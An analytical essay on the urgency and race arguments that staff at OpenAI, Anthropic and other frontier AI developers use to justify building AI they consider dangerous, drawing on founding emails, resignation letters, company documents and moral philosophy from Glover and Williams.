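# Urgency and race narratives as internal justifications at AI developers

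## What these arguments say and where they came from

Urgency and race narratives are the reasons people at AI companies give for quickly building a technology they consider dangerous. The companies are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly all human intellectual work. Many of their staff expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every domain, and some of them think superintelligence could kill everyone.

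Axios, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, collected what staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wrote within a few days in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because, he said, it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system does the research that produces a more capable one. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed the company was "trying its best". Days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough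 to go on scaling at full speed for much longer.

Many people who believe AI may be very dangerous keep building it because they regard doing so as the responsible thing to do. Anthropic gives this reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) concede that Anthropic is in a "peculiar position" because it develops AI while thinking that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet".

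### The three arguments

The replacement argument is that if we do not build the technology, a less careful developer will, so it is better that we do. The staying-ahead argument is that a careful developer must lead the field, because only the leader can make the field safer. The closing-window argument is that the chance to influence the outcome will soon be gone, so we must act now.

All three arguments appear in the companies' own documents. Askell and colleagues describe a bet that matches the replacement argument almost word for word. They write that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes the staying-ahead argument, that the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy for safety and good policy would not be enough. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla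 and a founder of OpenAI, made the closing-window argument in an email of January 31, 2018. He had just seen a chart of conference papers with Google far in front, and he told OpenAI's other leaders that without "immediate and dramatic action" everyone except Google would become irrelevant.

People tend to treat these arguments as one, but they support different conduct. The replacement argument supports taking part. Someone who accepts it still needs another argument for being first, which takes a great deal of capabilities research, work meant to make models more able rather than safer. The closing-window argument supports haste in general. A campaigner for a moratorium could use it as easily as a chief executive, since the chance to regulate may be closing too.

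### Telling a reason from an excuse

An internal justification is a reason that members of an organisation give themselves and each other for what it does, whether or not the reason is sound. For example, a surgeon who earns more by operating may still be right that the patient needs the operation. The fee is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it isn't evidence about whether the operation is needed.

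At AI companies, the same action often both makes money and serves the company's mission. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that this success is central to its mission because it pays for research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. That may well be correct, but it also means that an observer who sees only what the company does will usually learn little about its motives.

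Critics sometimes conclude that a claim is false because it is convenient. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argues that talk of AGI lends AI "a veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute says such talk keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. It could be right about these effects even if AGI were a year away. It offers separate evidence that AGI is not close, citing a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. That evidence looks weaker now, since Axios reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly invoking AGI's arrival.

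A more useful test is whether a company would change its conduct if a premise turned out to be false. For example, a company might justify its conduct by saying that its rivals are less careful, and then a rival might become just as careful or more so. A company that was really acting on that premise would have to do something different, so if it carried on exactly as before, it would need another reason, and critics could fairly ask whether the first one had ever affected its decisions.

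OpenAI's Charter once gave outsiders a way to check the company's conduct against its stated concern about a race. In it, OpenAI said it was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. OpenAI would judge which projects were value-aligned, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but it had still named in advance a circumstance in which it would give up the lead. In April 2026 OpenAI replaced the Charter's principles with new ones, which Index.vn described as a 180-degree shift on competition with rival labs. A company may have honest reasons for dropping an old promise, but outsiders lost one of the few ways they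 had to make that check.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a looser promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He gives three grounds against stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. To the last he adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he does not say there what would change his mind. The promise also shows a limit of the test. A developer with several reasons for the same conduct can honestly continue after one of them fails, so a critic first has to establish which reason the conduct depended on.

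A worse difficulty is that people can protect a premise from ever turning out false. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, makes this complaint about Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team. He writes that Anthropic pushes the frontier largely because it does not trust others to lead, which gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. The more charitable its staff become about OpenAI, the harder their own acceleration is to defend. He calls what he found in himself motivated reasoning, weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. These count as evidence that safety is more than an excuse, because a company that used it only as an excuse would have little reason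 to make such sacrifices.

### OpenAI, founded against Google

According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2024) in Musk's suit against OpenAI, he learned at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind, a British company then among the most advanced in AI. He tried to prevent the sale and failed. He began to host dinners on how to counter Google, and in 2015 he took his worries to President Obama. Musk's lawyers wrote this chronology to win a case, but they also filed the emails from OpenAI's founding as exhibits, which readers can consult independently of the lawyers' account.

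On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later, Altman sent a fuller plan for a lab whose mission would be "to create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

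Altman's May email is very short for a founding document. It goes from saying that nobody can stop AI development to saying that OpenAI's founders should be first, without considering alternatives such as slowing the work down or trying to make Google more careful. Altman doesn't argue that Google would do it badly, which Musk already believed. The word "first" puts the staying-ahead argument in the same sentence as the replacement argument, so both were present at OpenAI from the start.

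Altman offered to support regulation, and that spring he and Musk had been preparing an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. In the June email, Altman advised waiting to release it until the lab was under way.

Musk gave a more personal account when he testified in April 2026. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from the Google co-founder Larry Page, who had once called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "there was no counterbalance".

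Emails from OpenAI's first months also show fear of a rival influencing ordinary business decisions. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, asked Musk how much to offer new recruits. Musk told him to offer more. Either they hired the best people in the world, he wrote, "or we will get whipped by Deepmind", which was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another message that week he said he wanted the company to have "a high sense of urgency" and advised that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is ordinary advice for a start-up, but a company that follows it is likely to conclude that a rival is dangerous and close whether or not that is true.

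Within two years the founders were applying the argument to each other. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company that Musk would at first control, the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said they shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. Musk broke off the talks that day and left in early 2018. The Tech Emails Files, an online archive of documents from the lawsuit, includes a message he sent in December 2018, in which he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% and lamented that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. He later started his own AI company, xAI.

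### Anthropic, founded against OpenAI

OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29 that Amodei, who had led its work on the language model GPT-3, was leaving. In a public statement quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Altman thanked him and looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with the new project for years to come.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal describe a much angrier parting in an account based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, which To Vima republished in 2026. Some quarrels were about what AGI was for. In 2017 Brockman floated the idea of selling it to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. Others were about power. Amodei agreed to stay in 2018 on Altman's promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, then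 learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job. There were also fights over who could work on language models and who got credit for them. Amodei was angry that nobody had told him about a meeting with Obama.

A few weeks before leaving OpenAI, Dario Amodei wrote a memo dividing AI companies into two types. A market company, such as OpenAI, expects to improve the world by building and selling products. A public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. He left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues.

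Amodei was blunter in his private notes, writing, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) adds that Sutskever, who also left to found a rival, had compiled memos about alleged deceptions. Amodei now says much the same in public. The Decoder reported that he told an interviewer he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. Business Today (2026) quotes him asking why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

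Anthropic's official account, *Core views on AI safety* (2023), says that AI's impact might rival that of the industrial revolution and that "we aren't confident it will go well". Amodei's 2026 essay adds a mechanism that Anthropic calls the race to the top, in which market pressure leads rivals to copy a leading company's safety practices. Amodei writes that when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He admits a tension, because the method works better for the company in front, and being in front speeds up the whole field.

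The founders could have left over both grievances and principles, since people leave jobs for several reasons at once. But their argument itself relied on a personal judgement, because "a less careful developer" was someone they knew, and one of the premises was an opinion of Altman's character. Amodei had spent four and a half years at OpenAI, so he was far better placed to judge Altman than Musk and Altman had been to judge Google from outside. Those years also gave him his reasons to resent OpenAI's leaders, and no document can show how much of his opinion came from that resentment.

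That distrust has since become commercially useful. Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic talk about presenting the company as the "healthy alternative", and that Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies knowingly selling a harmful product. Each new company also gave the existing ones another competitor to cite.

### What counts as evidence of belief

No outsider can observe what an engineer at OpenAI believes. Internal messages are the closest evidence, since they record what people told each other before they expected the public to read it. But the OpenAI emails came out through a lawsuit, and each side chose what to show. OpenAI posted its own selection to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company. Musk's lawyers quoted Altman's sentence about Google but left out "anyway", a small slip that removed the word that expresses inevitability. Even a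 full record might not show whether Altman was sincere, because the May 2015 email was a pitch to a rich man known to fear AI. The lawyers say Altman "feigned altruism" to get start-up capital, but the email is equally consistent with sincerity.

Admissions against the writer's own interest deserve more weight. In the September 2017 message, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI. They gained nothing obvious by saying so, and the message is about as direct a record as exists of people at a frontier developer recognizing how their own motives had influenced them.

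Policy texts such as the Charter show what a company will publicly endorse, but they are poor evidence of what any one employee thinks, and companies rewrite them. Askell and colleagues wrote *Claude's Constitution* primarily for Claude and use it in training, so Anthropic is giving the replacement argument to the model as well as to its staff. Public essays are also meant to persuade, and Amodei's is partly a proposal for legislation. Readers can check such statements against what a company does when it expects less attention. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that tech companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

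Resignation letters come from people who know the company from the inside and no longer have to defend it, but these people are not a random sample. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, and even fewer leave and then publish, so their letters cannot show how common their doubts are among colleagues who stayed. He says he saw the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he had left and talked to hundreds of people elsewhere. Distance may have helped him see more clearly, but those people may also have given him new biases, and anyone who has quit a job has a reason to believe that quitting was right.

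Surveys could fix the sampling problem if they reached the right people. The survey that the AI Now Institute cites covered members of a scientific association for AI, so it is no guide to opinion inside Anthropic or OpenAI. In a poll of company staff, employees may give the answer they think their employer wants, and those with the most doubts may already have left. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to conditions such as a race or a deadline and observing how their choices change. They can establish cause and effect, which emails cannot. But the subjects are usually volunteers playing for small sums, so the results are at best a reason to look for the same effect among people who have billions of dollars and, as they see it, everyone's lives at stake.

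## The argument that a less careful developer would build it anyway

When Sam Altman told Elon Musk in 2015 that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first, he left out most of the reasoning. Written out in full, the replacement argument has four premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whatever we do.
2. If we stayed out, it would arrive hardly any later.
3. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
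4. Our care lowers the total risk by more than our taking part raises it.

A company could be right that it is the most careful developer and that AI is inevitable, and still make the world more dangerous by developing AI, because it brings more money, talent and competition into the field. Public debate is mostly about those two claims.

### Would someone build it anyway?

Musk once warned that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes". In June 2025, when he was already running xAI, he said he had been dragging his feet until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and would rather be a participant. *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) quotes these remarks. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they believe that superintelligence built with anything like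 present methods would kill everyone. In these remarks, Musk doesn't claim that he would be more careful than anyone else. He gives only the argument's first premise, that AI will be built anyway, which is a reason to prepare for AI but not a reason to help build it.

The premise is also less certain than it sounds. Sharpe (2025) points out in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that countries have held back from biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning. He admits that the comparisons are imperfect. The cloning one is weak because a ban on cloning people cost hardly anyone much money. A better reason for doubt is that frontier AI depends on huge numbers of specialised chips. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made this point in testimony to Canadian members of parliament, published by openparliament.ca. He said that the heads of AI companies are scared of what they are building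 and would like someone to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anyone can. He thinks they are wrong, and said that if nobody could get the chips and the energy for giant data centres, the race would not continue at anything like its current pace.

Someone may well build AGI eventually, but a company deciding whether to join the race needs to know what would happen over the next few years if it stayed out. The belief that AGI is coming anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because each company that joins for that reason gives the next one more reason to believe it.

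### How much does one company speed things up?

A company that grants all this can still say that it speeds up the field too little to matter. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined claims of this kind in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each taking one villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. No bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager, yet the villagers have lost as much food as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, a person who contributes a hundredth of it has done a hundredth of the harm, even if nobody can perceive so small an amount.

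AI companies are in a similar position. If ten of them together bring AGI forward by five years, each can say that its own share was hard to detect, but the world still has five fewer years before AGI arrives.

If one of Glover's bandits stays at home, the beans he would have taken stay in the bowls, but if a company stays out, a rival may build the model instead. If the rival would have trained an equally good model on the same chips in the same month, the company has added nothing by training its own. So the second premise is a factual claim about what rivals would have done.

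In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, published a list of things Anthropic had done to speed up AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was building a team to design its own chips and had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power. It was also spending heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and its model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow frontier AI development. That may fairly answer a charge of hypocrisy, but ordinary business can speed up AI development just as much.

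The list doesn't show how much Anthropic has accelerated AI, either. Chips are scarce, so some of that $500 billion may buy computing power that OpenAI or Google would otherwise have bought, but large orders also encourage manufacturers to expand. Rivals also learn from a leader. In the comments on Sharpe's essay, a reader called Larks suggested that if the leading country paused, the other might slow down too, because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Carl Shulman, who has long written on AI risk, partly agreed, but replied that the gap would still close and that the slowing would come mostly early on, when it mattered less. They were discussing the United States and China, but how much a leader's pause would slow its rivals is also a question for companies, and neither of them could estimate the size of the effect.

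### More careful than whom?

In another essay, *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that reckless companies will fall behind through their own incompetence. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the flight control system of the 737 MAX and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants, which supports the replacement argument by showing that a careless rival is a real threat. If reckless companies fell behind on their own, nobody careful would need to join.

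In the same essay, Yudkowsky and Soares then attack Anthropic's claim to be careful, saying that the company benefits because observers are "grading on a curve". Its chief executive has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and they argue that no ordinary industry would praise a company for restraint when the risk was that high. They may be right, but the replacement argument requires only that a company be more careful than its competitors. A company could meet that condition while taking risks that other industries would not accept.

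The argument depends largely on whether a developer's extra care would change the outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares think no team could build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, so a careful company would fail too. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Much of the dispute about whether Anthropic should exist is therefore a technical dispute about how hard alignment is.

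There is some evidence that Anthropic's products are better than a main rival's. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but says that its models are "obviously" less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. Good behaviour in today's products may not carry over to superintelligence, but outsiders can at least check it. It is harder for them to check whether the staff are right about everyone else. Coxon, in the thread announcing his resignation, wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Zarkesh's letter pointed out that they have an incentive to keep believing this.

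### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if other companies lead and 15% if a more careful developer leads, and that entering the race gives the careful developer a 30% chance of leading. Entering then lowers the risk by an average of 1.5 points (30% of 5), from 20% to 18.5%.

But our entry also makes everyone hurry. Suppose the added competition raises the risk by 2 percentage points, whoever leads. The total risk is now 20.5%, so we have done harm by entering, even though we are more careful than the others.

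Suppose our example also makes rivals 1 point safer when they lead. They lead 70% of the time, so this lowers the risk by another 0.7 points. Entering now removes 2.2 points of risk and adds 2, so the risk falls only slightly, to 19.8%.

In general, entering lowers the risk when

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*s* > *a*

where *p* is our chance of leading, *d* is how many points safer the world is if we lead, *s* is how many points safer we make rivals when they lead, and *a* is how many points the added competition costs. With the numbers above but no influence on rivals, we would need a 40% chance of leading to break even. With the influence, 25% is enough. If we have flattered ourselves, and our leading would make the world only 3 points safer instead of 5, the gain drops to 1.6 points and entering does harm again.

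The calculation also assumes that someone will build the technology. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments ban it, and that a ban would eliminate the risk. If we stay out, the risk is 18%. If we enter and the chance of a ban stays the same, the risk is about 17.8%, so entering still helps slightly. But if our entry adds another well-funded company with lobbyists and customers, and this halves the chance of a ban, the risk rises to about 18.8%. In that case, making AI harder to stop adds several times more risk than being careful removes.

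Investors' estimates give some evidence about which company will lead, and researchers can test two companies' models side by side. But nobody has measured how much a developer speeds up AI development or influences its rivals. Measuring either would require knowing what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic, so people can only guess at both. Small changes in the two guesses reverse the conclusion, and the people inside a company who make the guesses often own shares in it.

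### The race to the top

Amodei bases his case for Anthropic largely on influence. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that the company aimed to leave the world facing less danger from AI than it would have faced without Anthropic. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build it.

He describes several ways a careful company can change how other companies behave. It can publish safety techniques that competitors can then adopt. It can attract talented people by behaving responsibly, so that competitors have to behave as responsibly to hire them. And it can publish detailed analyses of the risks, so that the public can better hold every company to account.

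The most distinctive part is about hiring, in which recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding, and Amodei says the message works "almost without fail" once a few of them have delivered it. He says customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because no one directs it and people therefore underestimate it.

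Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but others describe the company that way. Coxon wrote that his colleagues were "locked in a race to get there first". According to CA23, Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control. A company could pursue both kinds of race at once. Amodei notes that a company that is behind can still have influence, though less of it. But in his October reply to Calvin, he wrote that the forces involved are "hugely more effective" at the frontier. If so, a company that wants more influence has to accept more acceleration, though neither has been measured.

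Being at the frontier may matter more for some kinds of influence than for others. Researchers outside the frontier companies can also publish safety techniques, though they often need access to the best models to develop them. Academics can inform the public about risks, although a warning counts for more when it comes from a company that stands to lose money by giving it. But only a company that competes for the same recruits can take them away from its rivals, and those recruits usually want to work on the best models.

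### What rivals have copied

The best-known candidate is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. One would expect this order if Amodei is right. But the British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Some of them may have been responding to that request, and the dates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

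CA23 contains a critic's concession that Anthropic "has probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices, meaning that they would not have made the improvements otherwise. This is the kind of claim that would support the argument, and it carries some weight because the critic thinks the strategy is a mistake, but it is still one person's judgement.

Amodei's reply to Calvin lists things Anthropic did for safety at a cost to itself, including strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the company lowers the total risk, because a company can give up a lot of money without changing what anyone else does.

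Some items on the list do affect other companies. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. A law binds rivals regardless of what they think of the company that supported it. Anthropic also agreed on its own to take in embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access, and a White House accord then advocated similar steps for the whole industry. If rivals follow, the dates and the reasons they give should make this a better test than the safety frameworks were.

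In at least one case, a rival moved the other way. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI stopped supporting export controls on advanced chips while Anthropic continued to support them. Rivals can also copy a bad example as easily as a good one. Calvin's list includes a revision in which Anthropic dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. If companies match Anthropic's promises because it made them, they may also feel free to drop theirs once it has done so. Anthropic's influence on rivals would then be smaller than it hopes, and could even be negative.

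### Glover's scientist and Williams's chemist

A person could accept every number in a calculation like this and still think it wrong to build something that may kill everyone. Philosophers argued about this kind of objection in the 1970s, using the example of chemical weapons.

Glover imagines a scientist considering a job developing weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that if he doesn't do it someone else will. Glover observes that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, and that most of us would not take them very seriously. Yet he thinks the argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. Asking what would happen if everyone acted that way doesn't help. A full description of the scientist's action has to include that others are ready to take his place, and once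 it does, we reach the same answer as before. If we leave that out, we can get terrible advice, such as telling one country in a balance of terror to disarm alone.

Glover's own answer is to count the side effects. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful work, which the person who takes the job instead might never have done. By accepting, he makes the work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he may improve the moral climate of science a little, and he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. The choice also affects the scientist himself. If he took the job intending to work as slowly as he could without getting fired, he would be lying every day, and Glover doubts that people can confine that kind of dishonesty to one part of their lives.

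Some side effects also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too. Nobody can predict where a spiral will begin. Refusals could spread this way, and so could decisions to join. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he doesn't think the side effects always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

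Glover's scientist claims only that his choice makes no difference, whereas AI companies claim that theirs makes things better. Their argument is closer to the case of George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Bernard Williams, arguing against utilitarianism, describes George as a newly qualified chemist in poor health, with small children and a wife exhausted from supporting the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such research. The colleague isn't keen on it either, but says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with greater zeal. He is offering George the job partly because this other man alarms him.

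Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences, so they should find it obvious that George should accept the job. Williams thinks many people would wonder whether accepting could be right at all. In his view, utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than what others do. He argues that utilitarianism attacks George's integrity by requiring him to take the job because of how another chemist would behave. Other people's bad projects would then determine what he does with his life, at the expense of commitments that make him who he is.

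In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot and offers a visitor, Jim, the chance to save nineteen by killing one himself. Williams writes that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". The captain would still have chosen to kill the captives. Someone who declines to found an AI company can similarly say that whatever a reckless rival builds afterwards is the rival's doing.

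Glover replies that other people may suffer when someone keeps his own hands clean. He names this attitude after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave man might see lies come into the world but would not let them come through him. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die so that he can avoid being a killer. Glover admits that we might admire Jim's horror of killing, but says we can admire someone's character without thinking he chose rightly. He also disagrees that people lose their integrity when they overrule a strong feeling. Someone revolted by animal experiments, for example, may think about medical research and decide that the first reaction was excessive.

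Glover's reply seems hard to resist when everyone's lives are at stake. If a company could cut the risk of extinction by several percentage points, it would be strange to refuse for the sake of its founders' integrity. But AI companies differ from George and Jim in ways that matter even if only consequences count. George is useful because he would push the research less, while a frontier developer gains its influence by pushing capabilities at least as hard as its rivals do. The captives are begging Jim to accept, but most of the people whom AI puts at risk have never been asked. Williams himself warns that examples like his leave out other options and the question of how someone got into the situation, and George, unlike the founders of an AI company, didn't set up the laboratory.

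### One employee and one company

If George refuses the job, someone else will take it, so his effect on the world is roughly the difference between what the two of them would do in it, plus whatever each would otherwise have done. A researcher considering a job at OpenAI is in much the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how such a person might reason that OpenAI will probably destroy the world without their help, that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down, and that the job meanwhile pays six or seven figures.

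A new company adds to the number of AI developers without replacing an existing one. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first, but Google stayed in the field after OpenAI was founded, and OpenAI stayed after Anthropic was founded. There are now three frontier developers where there might have been one, and each has raised its own money and ordered its own chips. "If we don't, someone else will" is fairly accurate for most individual jobs, because another person would fill the position. It is much less accurate for a company, because its competitors usually exist already and keep operating after it enters.

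If Anthropic shut down tomorrow, rivals would hire many of its researchers and take over much of its computing power. Someone could therefore think that its founders were wrong to start it in 2021 and also that closing it now would do little good.

Employees also aren't equally replaceable. Frontier companies pay enormous salaries to a few researchers because they think hardly anyone else can do the work. Amodei's account of hiring depends on rivals caring when they lose a candidate. A researcher can't sensibly believe both that choosing Anthropic puts pressure on OpenAI and that turning Anthropic down would have no effect on Anthropic. Glover similarly argued that Bertrand Russell's fame would have made his refusal matter far more than an unknown scientist's. Williams thought George was too obscure to set a precedent, but the founders of a company that governments consult are prominent enough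 to set one.

It is less clear how many people join for this reason. Krueger told the Canadian MPs that it is one motive among several, along with the desire to make "tons of money" and, for some people, the wish to see AI replace humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is clearly a motive, but probably not the main one. They put more weight on ordinary optimism and on people getting used to risks that would horrify a bridge engineer. They also suspect that many don't feel what they say they believe. They know some of the people involved, but they present much of this as a guess, and their evidence would fit several explanations.

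AI researchers now often say that if they don't build it, China will. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that nobody said this when OpenAI began, and the company's founding emails support them, since Altman named Google as the rival. But the emails also show that the founders were already arguing that someone else would build it anyway. The named rival has since changed but the conclusion hasn't, which gives some reason to suspect that the conclusion came before the argument for it. This isn't proof, because the field has also changed, and a threat from China could be real even if people noticed it late.

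### The duty to change the circumstances

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (So8res, 2026) writes that AI companies' leaders excuse their work by saying they can't stop AI development but can race more safely than the competition. He says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility also takes on an even greater one, to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*".

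This criticism is stronger than calling the replacement argument an excuse, because it applies even if all four premises are true. A company that builds AI only because others would build it anyway should regret that, and should therefore want an enforceable agreement that stops everyone, including itself. A company has far less excuse than George for not trying to stop the work, because he couldn't have closed the laboratory. Anthropic can speak to governments, and its warnings are credible because it would lose money if governments acted on them.

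By this standard Anthropic's record is mixed. Soares complains that when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead discussed whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. Soares says the nearest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A leader who wanted governments to stop AI development would have good reason to answer plainly. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

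Amodei had already called that autumn for democratic governments to regulate the pace of AI and for the United States to seek coordination with China. In his November essay he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These measures would change the circumstances if governments adopted them, and they would bind Anthropic too. They fall short of what Soares wants, partly because Amodei thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. But someone who thinks the benefits of AI are worth having is not relying on the replacement argument alone, and would presumably want to build it even if every rival agreed to stop.

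## How a reason to take part becomes a reason to lead

A company that accepts the replacement argument could take part in AI development from fifth place. It could train respectable models, publish its safety research and advise governments without trying to beat anybody. The staying-ahead argument requires much more, but people who start from the replacement argument can reach it by steps that each look small.

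We are more careful than other developers. Rivals and governments mostly listen to companies at the frontier, so we must be there to have any influence. The company in front has more influence than the ones behind it, so we should lead. Anything that puts our lead at risk is therefore a loss for safety, whether a long delay for testing, a refused contract or a law that would slow us more than others.

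By the end, a person who worried that AI companies were moving too fast has a safety reason for not slowing down.

### What evidence the steps need

Tests of current products can show that one company is more careful than another, but the staying-ahead argument depends on that company remaining more careful after years of competing for first place. The software designer Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found Anthropic's official account unpersuasive on this point because it didn't discuss the incentives of the founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face enormous pressure to accelerate. He wrote that if Anthropic claimed it would resist, it needed to justify that at length. The best evidence would be a record of its decisions over several years, especially those where being careful put the company at a disadvantage.

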